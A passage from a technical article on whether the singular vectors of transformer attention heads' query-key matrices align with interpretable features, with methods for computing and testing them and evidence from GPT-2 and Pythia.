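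Whether it has no drawback depends on the fixed matrix, Ω. Franco and colleagues assume that Ω already has a second pair of singular vectors, which are perpendicular to the first by definition, so there are suitable directions for the second features. The theorem therefore explains why a feature would move to those directions once the head has made them available, as happened after step 4,000 in the training run. It doesn't show that a head and its features, starting from random positions, will reach this arrangement together.

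The penalty also rests on the assumption that overlap is harmful. That is true in the toy model, where features occur independently, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can help when features occur together. They trained the same kind of autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often share a passage, so the reconstruction improves when their directions overlap and one contributes to the estimate of the other. The words formed clusters by meaning in a model with 200 dimensions, and the months formed a circle in one with 1,000. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training also penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

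Features in language models are correlated in much the same way, so the pressure that separates features in the toy model may be weaker in language models, or may even reverse for related features. The autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues had no attention head, so it doesn't show how the two pressures balance when a head has to distinguish December from Christmas. A toy model with an attention head could answer that open question.

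### How uneven the features of GPT-2 are

Theorem 2 asks how much unevenness alignment can tolerate. It writes the Gram matrix as

Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X),

where E_X is zero for isotropic features, and measures the unevenness by ‖E_X‖, the largest factor by which E_X stretches any vector. If τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖ is less than 1, the angle between u₁ and x₁ satisfies

sin ∠(u₁, x₁) < τ / (1 − τ),

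and the same limit holds for v₁ and y₁. The proof expands the inverse in Theorem 1 as I − E_X + E_X² − …, so that Ω* becomes x₁y₁ᵀ plus a small error, and then applies Wedin's theorem, which limits how far a small change to a matrix can turn its singular vectors.

Suppose the unevenness is c on both sides, so that τ = 4c² + 4c. At c = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a cosine of at least 0.96. At c = 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.62, and above about 0.11 the theorem no longer rules out a right angle.

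Franco and colleagues estimated c for GPT-2 small from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 24,576 directions in each layer. It ranged from 10 to 55, roughly 100 to 500 times the limit. The root-mean-square cosine between an SAE direction and the most crowded direction in its layer is between 0.12 and 0.27, compared with 0.04 if the directions were isotropic. The estimate uses only SAE directions and gives rare ones the same weight as common ones, but no plausible error in it would close a gap this large.

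Theorem 1 gives the read direction exactly, and a standard inequality then shows that its cosine with the feature is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_X. No proof can give a better guarantee from κ alone. For the SAE directions, κ is at least 11 in the most even layer, so the guaranteed cosine there is at most 0.55. In the least even layer, κ is at least 56 and the guaranteed cosine is at most 0.26. Many features may do much better than this worst case, but finding out how many requires an experiment.

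In the toy model, Franco and colleagues froze 20 features in 10 dimensions, with eight features of interest perpendicular to each other and to the rest. They then stretched the whole set along one random direction until c reached the levels found in GPT-2, and trained only the head. Even near the highest level of c, the mean cosine between the features of interest and their best-matching singular vectors was above 0.75, and anti-whitening raised it considerably.

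This is the only direct evidence on alignment at realistic levels of unevenness, and it is weaker than it looks. The head had ten left and ten right singular vectors, and the measure took the best match among the ten on the relevant side. In ten dimensions, a random direction has a best match of about 0.6 with ten perpendicular ones, compared with about 0.1 for a GPT-2 head. The stretching also pushes the features together. At c = 50, a feature's cosine with the stretched direction goes from 0.3 to 0.91. By Theorem 1, the read direction for such a feature would have a cosine of only 0.45 with the feature. But a single singular vector near the stretched direction would match several features at once, and the measure would count each match as a success. Anti-whitening has a similar side effect, because it turns almost any vector towards the stretched direction. Repeating the measurement with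 random perpendicular directions in place of the singular vectors would show how much of the 0.75, and of the improvement from anti-whitening, does not depend on what the head learned.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may align with such crowded directions, which they call cone directions, instead of with features. They take the interpretability results as a sign that many singular vectors do not. The frozen features also began in the arrangement that most favours alignment, and they had only one crowded direction, whereas SAE directions may be crowded along many.

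### More features than the head has dimensions

If a head of dimension H responds to more than H pairs of features, its singular vectors can't match every pair, so a researcher who relies on them will miss some.

To see what happens beyond the limit, Franco and colleagues trained heads of dimension 5 on 5 to 10 feature pairs and heads of dimension 10 on 10 to 20. The targets again declined from pair to pair. The features with the highest targets still had a singular vector each, and nearly all those with the lowest targets shared the last one. When two pairs share a singular vector, the head doesn't separate them, so the query feature of one also produces a high score with the key feature of the other. In these runs, the objection therefore applies mainly to the least important features, and most singular vectors remain good candidates.

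A head doesn't have to divide its dimensions this way, though. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows that one head can store far more pairs than it has dimensions. Suppose there are M items whose directions are all perpendicular to each other, and each item should attend to one other. Each item gets a random key vector of +1s and −1s, and its query vector is a copy of the key vector of the item it should attend to. In a head with 64 dimensions, a correct pair scores 64, and an incorrect pair typically scores between −8 and 8. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of M.

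The singular vectors of this head are useless for finding features. Each is a random-looking combination of all M items, with a typical cosine of about 1/√M to any one item (0.03 for a thousand items). This is true even though the features are perfectly perpendicular and isotropic and the head attends correctly. Corollary 1 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single pair of interest. Adler built this head by hand to prove that such a head is possible, so it doesn't show that training would produce one.

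However, trained heads can mix features when they have too few dimensions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads to find the key token whose two hidden variables matched those of the query. Each variable had several independent components, and the embedding directions were random and fixed. When the head had at least as many dimensions as there were components, each component in the query interacted almost entirely with its counterpart in the key. With fewer dimensions, the components of both variables all interacted with one another.

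Lee and colleagues did not compare these components with the singular vectors of the QK matrix, but a head that mixes them is unlikely to have a separate singular vector for each. Their components were all equally important, as were Adler's items, while the features in Franco and colleagues' overloaded heads had steadily declining targets. That difference may determine whether the mixing stays on the last singular vector or spreads to all of them. If so, some singular vectors would be worth examining in a head that responds to a few strong features and many weak ones, but possibly none in a head that looks up thousands of equally important associations.

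A head with enough dimensions may still hold only part of a feature pair. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) argues that a single unit of attention behaviour can be spread over several heads, and that one head can contain parts of several units. It cites a constructed case in which two heads together implement five units. The toy model has only one head, so it can't show how the singular vectors of several heads would divide up such a unit. It also lets that head's features of interest have their own dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads in one layer have up to 64 pairs of singular vectors each, which makes up to 1,536 directions in a 768-dimensional space. If the heads use most of these directions, their features of interest can't all be perpendicular unless many heads read the same features.

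## Computing singular vectors that are fit to be tested

In the toy model the head's score is exactly rᵀΩs, so we can decompose Ω directly. Heads in trained models also have bias terms, layer normalisation and, in many models, rotary position encoding. If we ignore these and decompose W_QᵀW_K, the singular vectors may not describe what the head does, or may describe it in different coordinates from the features. Even the right matrix's singular vectors can rotate by 30° when the weights change slightly. In any of these cases, a good or poor match with a feature may be an artefact of the calculation.

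### Building the matrix

Before a head in GPT-2 reads an activation x, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its 768 coordinates and divides by their standard deviation s(x). It then multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain and adds a trained offset β. We can move everything except the division into the head's weights. With G for the diagonal matrix of gains and P for the matrix that subtracts the mean, the query vector is

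W_Q(GPx/s(x) + β) + b_Q = (W_Q GP) x/s(x) + (W_Q β + b_Q).

So we replace W_Q with W_Q GP and the query bias b_Q with W_Q β + b_Q, and do the same for the keys. Researchers call this folding, and TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, has a function for it in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module. Because s(x) differs from token to token, we divide the activation by it rather than folding it into the weights. Franco and Crovella likewise include each token's scaling when they calculate what an earlier head contributes to a score.

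If we leave out the gains, the singular vectors describe activations that the gains have already scaled, so comparing them with directions in the residual stream is a mistake. A quick check for GPT-2 is to add up the coordinates of each singular vector with a nonzero singular value after folding. Each sum must be zero because P removes the mean.

The biases come next. Writing W_Q, W_K, b_Q and b_K for the folded weights and biases, and r and s for the scaled activations, the score is

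(W_Q r + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K s + b_K) = rᵀΩs + b_QᵀW_K s + rᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀb_K.

Franco and Crovella turn this into a single product by appending a 1 to every activation and adding a row and a column to Ω for the biases. *Beyond Components* does the same. The singular vectors then have 769 coordinates. We drop the last coordinate and rescale the rest to length 1 to compare one with a feature. If the last coordinate is 0.9, the rest has a length of 0.44, and the term depends mostly on the bias.

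Only one of the three bias terms, b_QᵀW_K s, affects attention in GPT-2. It makes the head attend more to some keys than others, whatever the query is. The other two terms contain b_K and are the same for every key token, so the softmax cancels them. But b_K still changes the singular vectors of the enlarged matrix, so it is best to set it to zero first.

The query bias can change the order of the singular values. Suppose W_Q is the identity, W_K is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, b_Q = (0, 2), and there is no key bias. The singular values are 3 and 2 without the query bias. Including it adds the row (0, 4) to the matrix and changes the singular values to 4.5 and 3. The pair that came second is now first, and its left singular vector is (0, 0.45, 0.89), which lies mostly along the bias coordinate.

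ACC++, the tracing method introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoids the extra coordinate by shifting the tokens. It finds vectors c_q and c_k such that W_Q c_q = b_Q and W_K c_k = b_K, so the score is (r + c_q)ᵀΩ(s + c_k), with Ω unchanged. These vectors exist as long as W_Q and W_K have full rank. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, each matrix's largest singular value is less than 1,000 times its smallest, so the calculation is numerically safe.

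Both treatments reproduce the scores exactly but give different singular vectors. Shifting the tokens seems the better default for comparisons with features, because the size of the appended constant is arbitrary. If we appended a 10 instead of a 1 and divided the bias entries to match, we would get the same scores but different singular vectors.

With rotary position encoding, a head has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. The predecessor of ACC++ decomposed each of these matrices separately. ACC++ keeps the matrix for distance zero and changes the tokens. If R_p is the rotation at position p, it replaces r with

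r′ = W_Q⁺ R_p W_Q r,

where W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q. In words, it calculates the query vector, rotates it, and finds an activation that would have produced the rotated vector directly. The same treatment of the key tokens leaves one Ω per head and one decomposition to calculate. (In a model with both rotary encoding and biases, the shift comes before the rotation, and the key bias no longer cancels, since its rotation depends on the key's position.)

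But this moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the features. Ω now acts on W_Q⁺R_pW_Qw instead of the feature direction w, and this vector can point in a different direction at every position. In the rotary toy model of Franco and colleagues, moving ten positions rotates the slowest pair of coordinates by 14° and the fastest by more than one and a half full turns. Decomposing the matrix for distance one may therefore be more informative for a head that nearly always attends to the previous token.

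Whichever treatment we choose, we should recalculate the attention scores for a few dozen prompts from σ_k, u_k and v_k and compare them with the model's scores. A difference that is the same for all keys of a query is harmless, but any other difference means the calculation is missing something. The check doesn't catch wrong coordinates, because unfolded weights applied to activations taken after layer normalisation also reproduce the model's scores exactly.

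Most software returns 768 pairs of singular vectors for a 768 by 768 matrix, but a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pairs with a nonzero singular value. The remaining 704 are an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions that the head doesn't use, so they don't belong in a list of candidates.

### Fixing the signs

Software returns each pair of singular vectors with an arbitrary sign. Without a sign convention, a vector's cosine with its counterpart at the next checkpoint can jump from 0.98 to −0.98, and an average over many checkpoints can be near zero even though the axis has hardly moved. A simple convention is to collect token pairs on which the head's attention is high and choose the sign that makes the average of u_kᵀr positive. We have to reverse both vectors together, because reversing only one makes the term lower the scores it used to raise.

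The signs of the cosines also contain information, which the definition of alignment discards by taking absolute values. Franco and colleagues note that in the toy model, the two cosines of a matched pair are either both positive or both negative. If instead u_k has a cosine of 0.9 with a query feature and v_k has a cosine of −0.9 with a key feature, the term *lowers* the score when both features are present, even though both absolute cosines are 0.9. We should therefore record the product of the signs alongside the absolute cosines.

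### Checking the gaps between singular values

As the toy model's equal targets showed, two terms with the same singular value σ fix only the plane that their singular vectors span. For any 2 by 2 rotation R,

σ [u₁ u₂][v₁ v₂]ᵀ = σ ([u₁ u₂]R)([v₁ v₂]R)ᵀ,

because RRᵀ is the identity.

Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but near ties cause almost the same trouble. Consider two matrices that differ in one entry:

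- rows (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 9.9)
- rows (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 5)

The two entries of 0.1 change the score of two unit vectors by at most 0.1 in either matrix, but they turn the singular vectors by very different angles. Without them, the singular vectors of both matrices would lie along the axes. Because the matrices are symmetric, the angle θ of the turn satisfies tan 2θ = 2 · 0.1/(difference between the diagonal entries). This is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for the matrix with 9.9, so θ is about 32°, and 0.2/5 = 0.04 for the matrix with 5, so θ is about 1°. A feature along the first axis would have a cosine of 0.85 with the leading singular vector of the matrix with 9.9, and more than 0.999 with that of the matrix with 5.

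Wedin's theorem, which Franco and colleagues used to prove their Theorem 2, gives the general rule. If we add a perturbation E to Ω, the sine of the angle by which the leading singular vectors turn is at most the size of the perturbation divided by a gap between singular values:

sin ∠(u₁, u₁′) ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂′),

and likewise for v₁. Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, u₁′ is the leading left singular vector of Ω + E, and σ₂′ is its second singular value. For a pair further down the list, the nearest singular value on either side matters, and the constant is slightly larger. In the examples ‖E‖ is 0.1. The gap is 0.16 for the matrix with 9.9, which allows an angle of up to 38°, and 5.0 for the matrix with 5, which allows only 1.1°.

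With 64 singular values, gaps are often small even when no two values look equal. If the values were evenly spaced from 20 down to 0.3, neighbours would differ by about 0.31, and a perturbation of size 0.1 could turn the leading vector by up to 28° in the worst case, when it mixes neighbouring pairs as much as possible. Random noise spreads over many pairs and usually turns the vector less. When plotting the singular values, we should leave out the 704 that would be zero without rounding errors, because on a logarithmic axis they stretch the scale so far that the other 64 can look equal.

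### Testing a subspace instead

A run of close singular values can still be tested as a group, provided there is a clear gap between the group and the rest. Wedin's theorem applies to the subspace they span, and the gaps inside the group no longer matter. In place of a cosine with one vector, we calculate how much of the feature lies in the subspace,

‖U_gᵀw‖ / ‖w‖,

where U_g has the group's left singular vectors as its columns. This measure is larger by chance for a larger group. A random direction in 768 dimensions scores about √(d/768) on a subspace of dimension d, which is 0.04 for one vector, 0.08 for five and 0.11 for ten.

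Such a result can't identify which vector in the subspace matches the feature, but we can still test the pairing between the two sides. If all singular values in the group are equal, every direction on the query side has a definite partner on the key side. We can multiply the estimated query feature by the transpose of the group's part of Ω and check whether the result points along the key feature. Two features can both lie in their subspaces and still fail this test if the head pairs each of them with some other direction.

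To decide which vectors need this treatment, we can add random noise to W_Q and W_K, recalculate the decomposition, and measure how far each vector turns. Neighbouring pairs of singular vectors may swap places, so we match each old pair to the new pair most similar to it on both sides. The noise should leave the head's attention weights practically unchanged on ordinary text. If a singular vector still turns by 30°, the head's behaviour hardly depends on the vector's exact direction, and its cosine with a feature means little.

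Neighbouring checkpoints provide a more realistic perturbation than random noise, because the differences between them come from training. Franco and colleagues tracked singular vectors through training in the toy model. For Pythia-160M, they used 130 checkpoints to follow the decomposition of attention scores, and the same checkpoints could also be used to test whether the vectors are stable. OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2, so artificial noise is the only option for that model.

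Checkpoints should be close together, because features can also move during training. If a feature and its singular vector turn together, they still match even though the vector looks unstable. But if the checkpoints are too close, the weights barely differ and almost any vector will look stable. We can tell whether they are too close by comparing the size of the change in Ω with the gaps between its singular values. Models trained from different random seeds can't be compared this way, because their residual streams have unrelated coordinates.

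Stability is necessary for a meaningful cosine, but it isn't evidence of alignment, because a random matrix with well-separated singular values also has stable singular vectors.

### Read direction or feature direction

By Theorem 1, a head with one feature pair of interest has a singular vector along the read direction Σ_X⁻¹x₁, which can differ from the feature direction x₁. We therefore need to know whether the vector we compare it with is a read direction or a feature direction. The weights of a linear probe are a read direction, so we should compare them with the raw singular vector. The difference of means, the vectors that earlier components write, and SAE decoder directions all estimate feature directions, so in principle the anti-whitened vector Σ_X u_k is a better match for them.

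*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the neuroimaging version of this correction with two channels that record brain activity under two conditions. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15).

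The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It gives twice as much weight to the channel with no information about the condition, because that channel helps to cancel the noise in the other. This raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives

(1.02 · 1 − 0.30 · 2, −0.30 · 1 + 0.15 · 2) = (0.42, 0),

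which correctly points to channel 1. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on the classifier's weights might cut in the wrong place.

For an attention head, the obvious substitute for the unknown Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the activations. If r = Σ f_i x_i and the strengths f_i are independent with variances a_i, then

Cov(r) = a₁x₁x₁ᵀ + a₂x₂x₂ᵀ + …

This is a multiple of Σ_X when all the variances are equal. In Theorem 1, each feature is present at strength 1 with probability p and otherwise absent, so the multiple is p(1 − p). We have to subtract the average activation first. Franco and colleagues show that the uncentred version contains an extra term p²mmᵀ, where m is the sum of all the features, and this term can be large if the features don't cancel.

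Real features are neither independent nor equally frequent. A feature present in 1% of tokens has about a hundred times the variance of one present in 0.01%, so common features dominate the covariance matrix. In the earlier example of three features at 120° to one another, the singular vector for x₁ lies exactly along x₁. If one of the other two features has four times the variance of each of the others, multiplying this vector by the covariance matrix turns it 30° away from x₁.

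That may not be a reason to avoid the covariance matrix, because Theorem 1 weights all features equally only as a result of how Franco and colleagues defined the teacher. A head trained on text meets common features more often, so training pushes it harder to ignore them. If it learned the read direction that estimates f₁ with the smallest squared error, that direction would be proportional to Cov(r)⁻¹x₁ for independent features, whatever their frequencies. In the example, it would lie 19° from x₁, and multiplying by the covariance matrix would recover the direction of x₁ exactly. The correction is therefore exact if the head weights features by variance but harmful if it weights them equally. A real head is trained through a softmax to predict text and may do neither.

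Correlations between features cause a different error. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, multiplying the least-squares read direction for one by the covariance matrix gives a mixture of both feature directions. The difference of means also mixes them, so the two estimates may agree closely and both be wrong.

Anti-whitening also raises the cosine we should expect by chance. Suppose one direction has 51 times the variance of the others, in line with the upper end of Franco and colleagues' estimate for GPT-2's features. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with that direction before anti-whitening and about 0.88 afterwards. Two unrelated vectors would then have an absolute cosine of roughly 0.77 with each other. To account for this, we can pass random directions through the same matrix and use their cosines as the baseline. We should also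 choose between the raw and the anti-whitened vector before seeing the results, since taking the better of the two makes a chance match more likely.

### The choice of coordinates

Cosines also depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose we replace every activation x with Sx, where S is an invertible matrix, and replace W_Q and W_K with W_Q S⁻¹ and W_K S⁻¹. Every query vector, key vector and score stays the same. The cosines between singular vectors and features also stay the same if S is a rotation, because both turn together, but they change if S stretches some directions more than others.

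The matrix from the first worked example, with rows (12, 4) and (11, 12), has the leading left singular vector (0.6, 0.8), and we can suppose that a feature lies exactly along it. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation turns the feature into (1.2, 0.8). To compensate, the rows of the QK matrix change to (3, 2) and (5.5, 12), and its leading left singular vector becomes about (0.23, 0.97). The cosine between the feature and the singular vector falls from 1 to 0.73, although the head gives every pair of tokens the same score as before. For instance, the query (1.4, 0.2) and the key (0.8, 0.6) become (2.8, 0.2) and (1.6, 0.6), and their score is still 20.

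Layer normalisation removes this freedom in principle. It divides each centred activation by its standard deviation, which is proportional to its length. Stretching one direction lengthens some activations more than others, and no fixed change to the weights can compensate for that. When every component takes its input through layer normalisation, the only changes of coordinates that preserve GPT-2's behaviour are those that preserve relative lengths after centring, essentially rotations and a uniform rescaling. This is another reason to fold the gains into the weights, since the singular vectors then refer to the coordinates in which layer normalisation computes length.

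In practice the constraint is weak. If one of 768 coordinates holds an average share of an activation's squared length, doubling it makes the activation only 0.2% longer, and the model could compensate for nearly all of the change. But if a head has a single term whose singular vector matches a feature at 45° to that coordinate, the same doubling would lower their cosine from 1 to 0.8. The toy model's coordinates are fixed much more firmly, because its autoencoder writes features with the matrix W and reads them with Wᵀ. Stretching a coordinate would break this link and spoil the reconstruction. Most features in a trained transformer have no such link, so the toy results may overstate how meaningful a cosine is in a transformer.

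We can make the cosines between singular vectors and feature directions independent of how the original coordinates are stretched by using coordinates in which the activations vary equally in all directions. We then decompose C_q^½ Ω C_k^½ instead of Ω and compare its left singular vectors with C_q^−½ w instead of w, where C_q and C_k are the covariance matrices of the query and key activations. If the features are independent and have equal variances, they are also isotropic in the new coordinates, so the read direction for a single feature pair is the feature direction and we don't need anti-whitening. However, the singular vectors now depend on the text used to estimate the covariances, and any error in w along directions in which the activations hardly vary is greatly magnified.

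## Testing whether attention splits into a few singular vector terms

Once we have a head's singular vectors, the quickest test takes a single run of the model. We pick a token pair that the head attends to, split its attention score into one term for each pair of singular vectors, and count how many terms it takes to make up the score. Franco and colleagues chose this test for trained models because it doesn't require knowing any feature directions. If the alignment hypothesis holds, a few terms should be enough.

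### Why alignment predicts few large terms

If the query token r contains features w_i with strengths f_i and the key token s contains features w_j with strengths g_j, term k of the score is

σ_k (u_kᵀr)(v_kᵀs) = σ_k · [Σ_i f_i (u_kᵀw_i)] · [Σ_j g_j (v_kᵀw_j)].

In a trained model we can calculate only the left side. Under the alignment hypothesis, one query feature lies along u_k and all others are nearly perpendicular to it, so the sum over i is close to zero unless the query token contains that feature. The sum over j is close to zero unless the key token contains the feature along v_k. The term is large only when both features are present.

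This keeps the number of large terms small even when each token contains many of the head's features. Suppose a head has 64 feature pairs, and each of the two tokens contains a random 8 of the 64 features on its side. On average, only 8 · 8/64 = 1 pair has both of its features present.

However, the features that are not of interest have to be closer to perpendicular than random directions are. Suppose all singular values are 1, a matched pair contributes a term of 1, and each token also contains 100 other features of strength 1 in random directions. In 768 dimensions, these features typically give a token a component of 0.36 along any singular vector. Each of the other 63 terms is then about 0.13 in size, and together they can easily add or subtract 1, as much as the matched pair contributes.

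### Why softmax calls for relative attention

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a large term may have no effect on attention. Suppose σ₁ = 10, the query has a component of 2 along u₁, and every key has a component of 3 along v₁. The first term then adds 60 to every score. Suppose also that σ₂ = 6, the query has a component of 1 along u₂, and one key has a component of 1 along v₂ while the others have none. The second term then adds 6 to that key's score alone. The head attends more to this key because of the 6, even though the 60 is a larger part of its score.

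Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore decompose relative attention, which is a key token's score minus the mean score of the other key tokens. With m key tokens and scores ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m, it is

ℓ̃_j = ℓ_j − (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} ℓ_i.

In the example, the first term becomes 60 − 60 = 0 and the second stays at 6. Because the score is linear in the key token, relative attention splits as neatly as the score does:

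ℓ̃_j = Σ_k t_k, with t_k = σ_k (u_kᵀr)(v_kᵀd_j),

where d_j is s_j minus the average of the other key tokens.

If the head gives token j more than the uniform share of attention, 1/m, then the token's relative attention is positive. This is because exp(ℓ_j) is then greater than the average of all the exponentials. That average is at least the exponential of the average score, so ℓ_j is greater than the average score.

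A token can have high relative attention without getting most of the attention weight. With scores of 1, 2 and −6, the first token has a relative attention of 3 but only 27% of the attention weight, because the second token scores higher. Relative attention counts all competitors equally, while softmax depends mostly on the strongest ones. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* attributes spurious components in earlier circuit traces to this linear substitute, and its method, ACC++, works with the softmax weights directly. A simple fix for this test is to also decompose the difference from the strongest competitor, using s_j − s_i in place of d_j.

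### Running the test

1. Choose a head whose function we know from other evidence, and find token pairs that it attends to. In their 2024 study, Franco and Crovella required one key token to get more than half of the attention weight. They left out the first token of the text, where heads usually put their weight when no other token is relevant.
2. Prepare the head's matrix and activations as in the last section, and calculate d_j and the terms t_k.3. Calculate how sparse the terms are.
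4. Rotate the u_k and the v_k at random, keep the singular values, and calculate the terms again for the same tokens. This is the rotation control, and it needs enough repetitions to show the range that chance produces.

Franco and colleagues use two measures for the third step. One comes from Rolls and Tovee, who in 1995 studied how sparsely neurons in the visual cortex of primates represent what the animals see:

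S(v) = (mean of |t_k|)² / (mean of t_k²).

Here v stands for the whole list of terms. If some of the 64 terms share the same nonzero value and the rest are zero, S is the fraction that are nonzero. The minimum of S is 1/64 for a head in GPT-2 small but 1/10 for a toy head with ten dimensions, so S values from the two heads aren't directly comparable.

The other measure, N_recon, is the number of terms we must add, starting with the largest, for their sum to reach the relative attention. The table shows both measures for several lists of 64 terms.

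| Terms | S(v) | N_recon |
|---|---|---|
| 64 equal positive terms | 1 | 64 |
| One positive term, the rest zero | 0.016 | 1 |
| 33 terms of +1 and 31 of −1 | 1 | 2 |
| One term of 10 and 63 of 0.01 | 0.018 | 64 |
| Products of independent Gaussian numbers | about 0.41 | about 4 if the total is one standard deviation above zero, about 12 if it is three |

N_recon can be too low or too high. If 33 terms are +1 and 31 are −1, they sum to 2, so two terms are enough to reach the total even though all 64 have the same magnitude. If one term is 10 and the other 63 are 0.01 each, the largest term supplies 94% of the total, but reaching the exact total takes all 64. Counting the terms needed to reach 90% of the total would fix the second problem but not the first.

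The last row describes a head whose singular vectors are unrelated to the features. If the projections of both tokens are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and all singular values are equal, the mean of |t_k| is 2/π and the mean of t_k² is 1, so S is (2/π)², or about 0.41. Unequal singular values lower S, to about 0.31 if they decline evenly from 20 to 0.3. A moderate value of S is therefore not evidence of alignment without a control.

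A moderate value of S isn't evidence against alignment either. In the example with one matched pair and 100 other features in random directions, S is about 0.29, even though the matched features lie exactly along their singular vectors. With 20 other features, S would be about 0.06.

### The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia

In the toy model, Franco and colleagues found the predicted pattern. Late in training, a token pair with one feature pair of interest had one large term. The terms were somewhat less sparse for token pairs with two feature pairs of interest, and much less sparse for token pairs with none. The size of a term also rose and fell with the strengths of the two features it matched.

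Franco and Crovella (2024) used 256 prompts from the indirect object task, with 106 names and 15 templates. Their rule for separating signal from noise counts terms as N_recon does, but for the raw score instead of relative attention. The count was usually 20 or fewer out of 64, and often 2 or 3. It was similarly small on the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, so the pattern doesn't depend on the task.

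The heads differed in ways that fit their roles. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one term, inhibition head 8.6 used about six consistently across the prompts, and name mover 9.9 used a larger set, though certain terms recurred.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The table shows that random terms can also give a count below 20, and the study did not include a rotation control. It isn't decisive that the same terms recur, because prompts from 15 templates have similar activations and any fixed set of directions would respond similarly to them. The raw score can also contain large terms that are the same for every key.

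The result for head 4.11 is hard to attribute to chance, but a single term can't fully explain how the head attends to the previous token. A single term ranks the keys by v_kᵀs, and the order is the same for all queries whose components along u_k have the same sign. To attend to the previous token, the head must score token 4 higher than token 5 when the query is token 5, but token 5 higher than token 4 when the query is token 6. Unless the query's component changes sign from one position to the next, other terms must contribute, perhaps by lowering the current token's score. Decomposing the difference between those two keys would reveal such terms.

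Another finding from 2024 doesn't fit the toy model. When a head in GPT-2 was *not* attending to a pair, a small and consistent set of terms still dominated the score, although not the same set as when it was attending. In the toy model, sparsity disappeared when no features of interest were present. GPT-2 may have features that prevent attention, and Franco and Crovella found that strongly negative terms matter for when a head stays inactive. Alternatively, a few terms may be large for nearly all tokens, whatever features those tokens contain.

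Franco and colleagues (2026) used relative attention and followed Pythia-160M through training. They studied 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the indirect object task, using a single prompt in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew. S fell during training in a curve much like that of the toy model with one feature pair, and by the end N_recon was typically between 1 and 4. Some heads became much less sparse than others. Because there was only one prompt, the confidence bands around these averages measure variation between heads, not how much the result would change with another sentence. For GPT-2, they averaged over 128 prompts with varied names, templates and objects, and N_recon was small for most heads.

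ACC++ identifies the contributions that a head's attention depends on. Most of the signals it found in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B used a single singular vector. But it removes contributions only until the attention weight falls below a threshold, so it can count fewer terms than the number that produce the attention.

### What the rotation control rules out

If the sparsity came from a few very large singular values, it would persist in the rotation control. Franco and colleagues found that it did not persist in Pythia, where S no longer declined over training when the vectors were rotated.

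*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) provides independent evidence that large singular values are not the cause. In the median head of GPT-2, the largest singular value accounts for only 5% of the sum of squared singular values, and it takes 49 of the 64 to reach 90%. Singular values this even would lower the chance value of S only from 0.41 to roughly 0.38.

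Lee also measured the attention scores themselves, on 256-token passages from five books. For each head, Lee arranged the scores in a table with a row per query and a column per key, subtracted each row's average, and calculated the table's singular values. In GPT-2's median head, two components were enough to explain 90% of the variance. In four larger models it took 8 to 11, compared with 38 to 75 for their QK matrices. Lee concludes that attention is compressible because of the data, not the weights.

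Lee's finding does not explain sparse attention decomposition without alignment, because the two findings concern different components. Lee's components are patterns over the tokens of one passage, and a single pattern can use all 64 of the head's singular vectors if the activations behind it point in a direction that mixes them. Simple data can therefore explain why a passage has few attention patterns, but not why a few of the head's singular vectors supply the attention on a token pair, or why rotating them removes the effect. Those two results require at least some singular vectors to line up with directions that are prominent in the activations, whether or not these directions are features.

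### A direction that all tokens share

Transformer activations tend to share a few large components, so they point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, which increases the size of their dot products and allows sharper attention. A singular vector along such a shared direction could dominate a head's attention without matching any particular feature.

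Relative attention removes part of this problem, because if all keys have the same component along a cone direction, that component cancels in d_j. But a component that all queries share doesn't cancel, and it magnifies any difference between the keys along the partner vector.

The rotation control doesn't detect when a large term comes from a component that every query shares. Suppose a head has 64 equal singular values of 1, and every query has a component of 10 along u₁. The attended key exceeds the average of the other keys by 2 along v₁, and all other components are random with a standard deviation of 1. The first term is 20, and S is about 0.12. A random rotation spreads the shared component over all 64 vectors, and S rises to about 0.41. A feature present only in this query would give the same two values of S.

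The change over training also fits both explanations, because the drift develops during training too. Both could also explain why heads use different terms when they attend and when they don't, because the 2024 rule counts only positive terms, and a term along a cone direction can be positive for one key and negative for another.

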